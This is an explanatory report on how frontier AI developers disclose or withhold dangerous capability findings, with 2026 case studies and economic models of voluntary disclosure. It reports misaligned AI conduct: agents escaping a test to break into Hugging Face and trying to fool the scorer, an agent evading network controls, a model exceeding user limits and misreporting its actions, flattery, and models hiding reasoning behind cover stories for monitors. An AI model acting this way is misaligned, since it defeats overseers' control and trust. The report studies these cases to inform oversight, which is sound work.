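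It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much people helped the model. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland told the magazine that people should treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. OpenAI acknowledged some exceptions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two prominent results that did not follow the standard procedure, one of them a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis that people had edited for readability.

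Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof for about six weeks, choosing which directions to explore while Claude developed the arguments. He says Claude far surpassed him near the end, but the Lean code cannot show whether a less expert user would have reached the proof with Claude.

OpenAI wrote that the "total number of tokens" needed to solve Astra's ten problems would cost roughly $2,000. Willison and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) both took this to mean $2,000 for each problem, or about $20,000 in total. Either way, the figure covers only the search for these ten solutions. OpenAI's average for October was the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, whereas it reportedly spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, according to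 The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

To measure a capability, a tester must choose the problems in advance and count the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom did this in *FrontierMath Erdős* with 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Each model had to work alone, with a $300 budget per problem, and give its answer in Lean. Astra solved about two of the problems, or 3%.

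This does not contradict OpenAI's announcement, because Bloom had chosen problems partly for their difficulty. But someone who had read only about Astra's ten successes would probably have expected a higher score. Adamczewski and Bloom could run the test because Astra was no longer secret. Outsiders cannot test the models behind the October manuscripts and the Riemann proof unless the companies give them access.

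### How much AI research do the models do?

A model that speeds up AI research could bring other dangerous abilities sooner, so progress in this area matters more for safety than progress in mathematics. It is also harder to check, because the companies do the research in-house and rarely publish it.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI used its own measurements to decide that it had met the definition. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

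Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index that month. The index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

Claude might lead many routine tasks while people still do the work that limits progress, so the 26% figure does not mean that Anthropic's research is 26% faster. The figure also depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and weights them. The increase since February is more informative than the figure itself if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the underlying work.

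Neither measure corresponds to a threshold in the companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI's "intern" label is separate from its High and Critical thresholds. Anthropic's index shows movement towards its automated-research threshold, but not how far away that threshold still is.

### The training figures in "Perplexity and Intelligence"

In November 2026 Pachocki published an essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, with figures on the company's progress in pretraining. This is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of data. OpenAI tests the model on data that it has kept out of training and calculates its log-perplexity:

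$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave each correct token $x_i$ after seeing the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A lower score means better predictions. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and a score of 0.76 to about 47%.

Pachocki gave scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's internal code. He wrote that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics had appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. He expected more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

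Companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledged that the numbers would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the essay's graph also includes an internal model with a better score than GPT-6.2. The public could therefore see that OpenAI had made further progress, but not what the new model could do.

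Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to train models past a limit until they had reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible goal was to find a replacement for the current method, monitoring a model's written reasoning, which he expected to become less reliable. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not propose a first limit or a date.

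Perplexity has serious weaknesses as the basis for such a limit, and Pachocki listed several of them himself. Scores depend on the test data and on how a company divides text into tokens, so outsiders cannot easily compare different companies' figures. Microsoft published a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models, but only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens.

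A limit based on perplexity alone would also miss improvements made after pretraining. According to thezvi, OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. That period included o1 and o3, whose gains came mainly from training models to reason, one of the largest advances of recent years.

In a footnote to the essay, Pachocki attributed the rapid improvement in OpenAI's scores during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automated research. But he wrote that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thought a sudden run of discoveries in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, was conceivable as soon as 2027.

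### How much do these disclosures reveal about the best internal models?

The public now knows that OpenAI and Anthropic have had unreleased models capable of major mathematical research, and much of this information no longer depends on trusting the companies. It is consistent with the claim by sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) that the internal models are far more powerful than the released ones.

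The proofs show the least these models can do in mathematics, but they are a poor guide to other fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond subjects such as mathematics and coding. The figures on automated research concern a more worrying ability, but outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity tracks general progress but does not show which abilities a model has gained.

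OpenAI published Astra's ten proofs on 1 August, six days before its notice that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. The company may have had nothing firm to report about that danger when it published the proofs, but nobody could have learned of it by checking them.

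## Which findings came out late, through others, or not at all?

Most of the cases so far are findings that a developer chose to publish, so they can't show how often developers have found something and kept quiet. Ten announcements would be a good record if developers had made twelve findings and a poor one if they had made a hundred, but the public would see the same ten announcements either way.

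Some findings reached the public by another route, such as a safety report published weeks after the product, a break-in at another company, or a reporter's sources. These cases show that developers sometimes stay silent, but not how often. Like voluntary announcements, they are a biased sample. They leave out findings that never became public, and they overrepresent dramatic events and companies whose staff talk to reporters.

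A silence counts as documented only if there is evidence that the developer had a finding and published it much later or never. The developer may instead have had the results without understanding them, or may never have run the test. Outsiders often don't know whether there was anything to announce.

### Late and missing safety reports in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI released four products before publishing a safety report or without publishing one. Google and xAI call their reports model cards, which are usually shorter than OpenAI's system cards.

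| Product | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

Of the four, deep research is the clearest documented case of silence. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had done safety testing and reviews before releasing the tool to Pro subscribers. It therefore had at least some of the results behind its warning about novices and biological threats more than three weeks before the public saw them.

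Google told the news site TechCrunch that it regarded the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* objected that for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Transformer conceded that Google may not have broken its White House pledge, which sets no deadline for reports. A company can also postpone its duty to report by calling a model experimental while the public is already using it.

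OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. This explanation has some merit, because OpenAI released the more capable o3 two days later with a full card. But OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier. There is no sign that it had a dangerous finding about GPT-4.1, so the lack of a card may not mean that a finding went unreported.

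The delay for Grok 4 was the longest, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for it in public.

All three companies have since published reports at some of their launches. OpenAI published system cards with ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, and in May 2025 it opened a web page for the results of its routine safety tests. Google published a safety report with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI published a model card with Grok 4.1 the same month.

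A company may not disclose a finding even when the usual documents exist. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt "off". OpenAI released the update anyway, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". The public learned of the testers' doubts only after the update had gone wrong.

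Industry experts also told CNBC that companies were taking more shortcuts in safety testing to keep up with their rivals. If so, some companies may have announced nothing because they hadn't looked for dangerous abilities. From outside, this looks the same as testing for them and finding none.

### The unnamed model in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A model that OpenAI had never mentioned in public was mainly responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) give most of the dates.

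| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees models in testing reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
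| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI didn't know either for the next four days.

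In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the Hugging Face incident to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The term "pre-release" suggested that the second model would go on sale soon. A week later, OpenAI corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype for internal use that it had never intended to release and had now deactivated and encrypted. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company called it Internal Model 1 and said it was comparable in scale to Sol.

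The correction matters because OpenAI's promise to publish test results would not have covered a model it didn't intend to deploy. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public would probably not have heard of this model.

The incident showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in real systems with nobody directing it. Constantin reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, doing much of this within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with each other without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that abilities it had previously seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings".

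These facts show only roughly what the unnamed model can do, because agents running on Sol also took part. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test and let some of them reason for far longer than it allows for customers. The public knew what the unnamed model had done to one company, but OpenAI's July statement gave no test scores for the model and no rating under the Preparedness Framework.

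The reporting lag in this incident depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to the attack, but about eight weeks after a team first saw models get onto the internet. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of what that team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted to measure from when a developer "first observes" a capability, but in a large company someone has to decide whose observation counts.

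OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. According to Metz, in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, the company said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand the attack and judge what models could now do. It also had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and might have traced them to OpenAI. Disclosing the incident on 21 July was much better for the company than being accused of it later. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

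OpenAI's first account, in July, was also wrong about why the models had broken in. It said they did so to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The public learned this because OpenAI had invited the two organisations to investigate and given them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR said this set "an excellent precedent".

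OpenAI also limited the investigation by asking METR and Redwood to cover only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Jackson and Ford (2026) called the investigation's limits "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's technical report left out the company's instructions to the agents, and OpenAI didn't answer her question about them.

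The public may not know about every model involved. OpenAI named only two in July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an unnamed source's claim to Bloomberg that a third model, unreleased and only partly trained, had also taken part.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes carried on without asking for permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe, and it did not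 always report accurately what it had done.

This was the Journal's exclusive, but unlike in the leak that revealed Claude Mythos, a senior OpenAI employee explained the decision on the record. Outsiders can't tell whether the newspaper found the story and asked for comment or OpenAI offered it. If OpenAI offered it, the report was close to a voluntary announcement, made through a newspaper instead of the company's website.

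The public got very little detail. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal did not say which two. OpenAI had no obligation to publish a system card for a product it wasn't releasing. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the company planned to keep refining the underlying model and might use the work in later versions of GPT-6. If it does, outsiders will have no published results from September to compare with the later model's.

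Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that companies announce new abilities. Their proposal would not have required OpenAI to disclose the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was how the model behaved. Yet a model's tendency to exceed its instructions may matter as much as its skill, especially when it can hack.

OpenAI itself disclosed a different problem three days before the Journal's report. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during training got around the company's network controls and used a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

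OpenAI disclosed the incident five days after it happened, and no outside company had announced a break-in first. This is the best evidence that OpenAI will sometimes report an incident it could have kept to itself. But the company was under close scrutiny because of the July attack, and it was pausing work on its most capable models, which would have been hard to explain without mentioning the cause.

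### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

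Neither company denied the report or addressed the claim about cover stories in the replies that Axios printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might slow its work at its own expense. Anthropic also said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work.

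Two dozen is a lot of anonymous sources, and they probably didn't all invent the same concerns. But readers can't tell how many had seen the tests and how many had heard about them from colleagues. Axios didn't break down the sources by company or name the models, so a claim about deceptive reasoning might concern only one developer. The article also gave no test results or dates. People who agree to talk to a reporter may be more worried than colleagues who don't.

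Parts of the report fit what the companies had already published. OpenAI had warned in September that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and Pachocki expected this kind of monitoring to become less reliable. The Hugging Face incident had shown that OpenAI could lose control of an internal model. The sources added two claims that outsiders have no way to check: that the problem was worse in newer models, and that many of the people building them doubted the plan to sell them.

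Later articles added no independent evidence. Farrell (2026), in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, wrote that employees "have been butting heads with executives" over models that posed a danger to humanity. This is a stronger claim than Axios made, though Farrell relied on the Axios article. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* was more careful, noting that Axios named none of the employees and printed no answer from executives to the charge about profits. It also quoted the commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the companies had begun to change in June, and pointed out that this was a personal impression.

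Members of Congress responded quickly to the report. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. Testimony under oath would solve some of the problems of anonymous sourcing, because Congress could ask each witness what they had seen and when. But the employees would have to give up their anonymity and perhaps their jobs.

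### Which developers have spoken early?

OpenAI has made the most early announcements and also has the most documented gaps. The two are probably connected, because a company that publishes a lot gives outsiders more dates to compare. For example, the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June are known only because it disclosed them in its technical report.

| Developer | Findings announced before release | Documented delays and gaps |
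|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3's scores, the biology forecast, Astra's cyber rating, mathematical results | Late card for deep research, none for GPT-4.1, the model behind the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos known first from a leak, the Riemann proof from an employee's website |
| Google | Mathematical Olympiad result, cyber forecast | Late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
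| xAI | Unknown | Late model card for Grok 4 |
| Meta | Unknown | Promoted scores from a version that developers could not get |
| Leading Chinese developers | Unknown | Unknown |

The two most similar cases are from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the move to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. OpenAI has recently said more than Anthropic about its own research progress. After Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures in November, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, thanked the company for sharing "more than Anthropic did", according to thezvi.

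Google's nearest equivalent to the Astra notice is a 2025 forecast, reported by Transformer, that Gemini could reach a "critical capability level" in cybersecurity within the "next few months". Google uses this term for any of the danger thresholds in its safety framework, so it does not correspond to OpenAI's Critical rating. OpenAI made a similar forecast about biology that June, but Google's had a rough time limit that outsiders could hold it to.

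The Axios report covered only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is little evidence about Google. Google may have similar models and employees who don't talk to reporters, or it may have no such models.

The "unknown" entries for xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers do not mean that these companies hid findings, since they may have had none. A developer whose models are somewhat behind the leaders may reach a dangerous level of ability only after a rival has announced it, which leaves less to announce. It may also have tested too little to know. xAI's late model card is evidence of slow paperwork, but not of whether xAI had found something alarming in Grok 4 before the release.

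Meta and several Chinese developers have also published the weights of many of their models, so anyone can test them and learn much of what a missing safety report would have covered. But this testing can't start until the model is released, and by then the developer can no longer withdraw it.

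## Would companies keep announcing findings without a rule?

Companies would probably keep announcing findings that make their models look impressive, because investors and customers reward them for it. They have weaker reasons to announce that a model is dangerous, especially when the danger is serious enough to delay a product or bring in regulators.

Economists have studied a similar problem since about 1980, mostly for companies deciding what to tell buyers or shareholders. They found that under certain conditions a company will reveal almost everything it knows even if no law requires it to, but frontier AI meets few of those conditions.

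### The argument that no rule is needed

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that sellers will disclose quality voluntarily in 1981. If sellers know how good their products are and can prove it for free, the seller with the best product will do so. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers have something worse, so the best of those sellers gains by disclosing too. This continues until only the seller with the worst product has no reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling.

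Smith gives an example using students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes for a Stanford University course. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer should then expect a silent student to have about 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their average. Once they do, the employer's estimate for a silent student drops to 2.45, and more students reveal theirs.

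If AI developers were in the same position, the public could assume the worst about any company that kept quiet about biological weapons, and companies with better news would hurry to share it. But the argument has four conditions:

- The audience knows that the company has a finding.
- The company can prove what it says.
- Speaking costs little.
- Everyone agrees on which findings are good news.

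Benchmark scores come closest to meeting these conditions. Buyers expect a developer to have scores for a new model, outsiders can often check them after release, and almost all potential buyers prefer a higher score. If a developer leaves out a well-known test, people may suspect that its model did badly. Findings about danger are much further from meeting the conditions.

### When the public doesn't know whether there is a finding

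People can't infer bad news from a company's silence if the company may have nothing to report. Before the Hugging Face incident, nobody outside OpenAI could have asked for test results on Internal Model 1, because they didn't know it existed.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price if released but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the managers have any news, so a manager who withholds bad news can look like one who has none. Smith suggests that this model suits drug companies, because outsiders can't predict when their trial results will arrive. Outsiders also can't predict when tests of unreleased AI models will produce results.

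A simple version shows how much a company can hide. Let $x$ be a model's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company has a finding, meaning it knows $x$, with probability $p$. It can reveal $x$ truthfully or say nothing, but it can't prove that it has no finding. It wants the public to think the model is as capable as possible, so it reveals high values and hides any below a cut-off $t$.

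A silent developer may have no finding, which has probability $1-p$, and then the public's best guess is the overall average, $1/2$. Or it may be hiding a finding below $t$, which has probability $pt$, and then the average is $t/2$. The public can't tell which, so its estimate is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. At the cut-off, the developer does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this estimate must equal $t$:

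$$\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2}+pt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p)+pt}=t$$

Multiplying both sides by the denominator, doubling, and collecting the terms gives:

$$pt^2+2(1-p)t-(1-p)=0$$

Now let $s$ be the square root of $1-p$, so that $1-p=s^2$ and $p=1-s^2$. The equation becomes $t^2=s^2(1-t)^2$. Both $t$ and $1-t$ are positive, so taking square roots gives $t=s(1-t)$, and therefore:

$$t=\frac{s}{1+s}$$

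If $p$ is 0.75, then $s$ is $1/2$ and $t$ is $1/3$. Out of 100 developers in this position, 25 have no finding, 25 have a result in the bottom third and withhold it, and 50 announce their results. The public sees 50 silent developers whose models have an average capability of $1/3$, so a developer with a result just above $1/3$ gains by announcing it.

| Chance that a developer has a finding | Share of findings it hides | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
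|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 96% | 17% | 80% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

As the public becomes more certain that developers have findings, silence looks more suspicious and developers can hide fewer findings. When the public is fully certain, the disclosure model predicts that developers reveal everything, which is called complete unravelling. A company therefore finds it harder to hide a result if outsiders know when it tests its models, for example because it reports on a regular date.

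### A company that wants to look safe

The calculation so far assumes that the developer wants to look capable. A developer worried about regulators may want people to think its model is less capable than it is, at least in biology or hacking. The mathematics is the same with the scale reversed. If $p$ is 0.75, this developer reveals every result below $2/3$ and hides the top third.

The hidden findings are the ones the public most needs. The public would correctly worry more about a silent developer and estimate its model's capability at $2/3$ on average, but models with hidden results would average $5/6$. The public could not distinguish a developer hiding a result of 0.95 from one that had never run the test.

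Real developers won't hide exactly a third of their findings, because the model leaves out conscience, lawsuits and leaks, and assumes the company speaks only once and cares only about what people think of it immediately afterwards. But the model shows that the public can draw sensible conclusions from silence and still miss the worst cases.

### When a developer can't prove that a model is safe

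If companies wanted to look safe, unravelling would have to start with the developer of the safest model proving that it was harmless. That is hard to prove once a model scores well on the tests normally used to rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous biology capabilities in Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had the same difficulty with Astra's cyberattack capabilities. A developer whose model is harmless may therefore have no convincing way to distinguish itself from a competitor that is hiding something.

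Proving that a model can do something is easier than proving that it can't. Anyone with the right software can check a proof written in Lean, and a software maker can confirm that a reported flaw is real. An announcement of a new ability is therefore more believable than a reassurance that a model lacks one, whatever the company's motives.

### When speaking is costly

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia published a model in which everyone knows that the company has a finding, but speaking has a cost, $c$. The company speaks only if the improvement in the public's opinion is worth more than the cost. With $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, a company that wants to look capable has a cut-off, $T$, that satisfies:

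$$T-c=\frac{T}{2}$$

The company gains nothing by revealing a result $T$ when that result, minus the cost $c$ of revealing it, equals the public's estimate if the company stays silent. This happens at $T=2c$, so the company hides any result below $2c$. If the cost is 0.1, a tenth of the whole range of capability, the company hides the bottom fifth of results. If the cost reaches 0.5, it never announces a result. A company that wants to look safe rather than capable would hide the top fifth at a cost of 0.1.

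Announcing a finding can cost an AI company money by giving useful information to competitors or worrying customers. The largest costs may come from the company's own safety framework, because declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can oblige the company to add safeguards, delay a release or stop development. GovAI notes that one justification for rewriting Anthropic's policy in 2026 was that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause.

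A company can also avoid reaching an official conclusion so that it has no formal finding to announce or hide. Precautionary designations reduce this problem.

In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is the same for every finding, and Smith notes that economists often criticise this assumption. For AI, the cost probably rises with the danger a finding reveals, so developers would have the most to lose by disclosing the most important findings. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, only a Critical rating could lead the company to halt development.

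The company also bears all the downsides of an announcement but gets only part of the benefit. If a warning leads hospitals to update their software sooner, the hospitals and their patients benefit, but the developer may get nothing. So even a company that judges its own interests perfectly will sometimes stay silent when an announcement would be better for everyone else.

### One announcement, several audiences

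A frontier developer wants to look both capable and safe, because its announcements reach people with different concerns. Investors want evidence that the company is ahead. Customers want a powerful model that won't damage their systems or be withdrawn after a safety scare. Regulators may restrict a model that seems too dangerous.

The effect on competitors depends on what they learn. Smith distinguishes between news that only one company can benefit from and news that the whole market is promising. A company gains by revealing a private advantage if this discourages competitors, but loses by revealing an opportunity they can also pursue. OpenAI's o3 scores suggested that OpenAI was ahead, but they also showed competitors that training models to reason was worth the money.

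Silence protects a company less if its competitors are going to invest anyway. Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton showed this in a 1990 model of a company that fears a new competitor. If the newcomer will probably enter the market whatever it hears, the company has little reason to hide good news from investors. The largest AI companies are already spending heavily to catch up with one another. They may therefore have less reason than it seems to hide the fact that a model has a new ability, though the method behind it is still worth protecting.

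Alfred Wagenhofer (1990) found that a company may disclose only moderate results if its good news might provoke someone to act against it. It hides the poor results because they would disappoint investors, and the best ones because they would provoke a response.

For an AI developer, this would mean announcing models that are impressive enough to attract customers, unless they are alarming enough to prompt restrictions. The cases only partly fit this pattern. OpenAI's December 2024 preview of o3 fits it, since the company reported benchmark scores without mentioning capability thresholds, but in August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its highest cyber threshold.

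A developer can also share different information with different audiences. Anthropic published a summary of its biological tests on Opus 4 and gave the complete results to its testing partners. OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. Private briefings let a company satisfy officials without alarming customers or helping attackers, but they also make it easier to leave the public uninformed.

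### Why companies sometimes announce bad news

Smith cites a 2020 study of earnings forecasts that found company managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests they may do so because they want a reputation for honesty, fear being sued for keeping quiet, or expect the news to help the business later.

All of these could apply to AI developers. OpenAI gave transparency as its reason for publishing the Astra notice, and after the Hugging Face incident it badly needed people to trust its statements. A company that expects a finding to leak can look more responsible by announcing it first. A warning may also be good advertising, as critics of the Mythos and Astra announcements suspected. Some executives and researchers presumably want the public to know about a danger, whatever the effect on the business.

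These reasons are real, but their strength depends on circumstances. A reputation for honesty is worth less to a company that is short of money or falling behind, and the fear of a leak matters less when only a few people know about the finding. The conduct of companies that have announced findings early is also little guide to how others would behave. A good record under close scrutiny in 2026 is therefore only modest evidence that developers would keep announcing findings if the attention faded.

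### What restaurants did with hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene is a useful comparison because cleaner restaurants should want to show their scores. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced a requirement for restaurants to display their health inspection grade of A, B or C in the window. The National Restaurant Association strongly opposed the requirement, although only the dirtiest restaurants would have had a reason to object if unravelling worked perfectly.

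In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants, inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Scores also rose in cities in the county that did not at first require restaurants to display the cards. This is some evidence that companies will disclose without a rule, but those restaurants already had a grade from a public inspector and could see the requirement spreading to neighbouring cities.

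In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed the health result. Using more data on hospital admissions and reported illnesses, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found the same improvement when they applied the original method to other counties in the region, none of which had changed its grading.

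The reanalysis doesn't settle whether restaurants became cleaner, but it removes the best evidence that grading made people healthier. Scores can also rise because inspectors grade more generously. An AI disclosure rule could fail in the same way if developers reported more and better test results while the danger stayed the same.

AI is also a harder case than restaurants. Everybody prefers a clean kitchen, an inspector can visit it, and diners know that every restaurant has been inspected. None of these conditions holds for a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

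### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company can deal with much of this problem by promising in advance to publish its results, whatever they are. It then can't reveal the flattering findings and hide the rest without breaking its promise. Safety frameworks contain promises of this kind, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their frameworks.

#### OpenAI, April 2025

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had dropped the Low and Medium ratings, which it said had played no practical part in its decisions. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. Fortune reported that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

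OpenAI said that the framework was for severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not fit. It would instead handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. This is a reasonable way to focus a safety policy, but it means that evidence of a model being extraordinarily persuasive would not count as a finding under the framework.

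The company also gave broader reasons for the revision. It was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. It expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon, so it wanted to plan safeguards earlier.

OpenAI also specified what it would publish for major deployments, including the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model. For a model above the High threshold, it would also describe the safeguards. It could redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. New internal documents called Safeguards Reports would describe the safeguards in more detail for the leaders who decide on a release.

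The framework requires testing in more cases than it requires publication. OpenAI committed to testing AI agents that it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier, but not to publishing the results. Its announcement was worded slightly differently, promising to publish findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI justified not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 by saying that it was not a frontier model.

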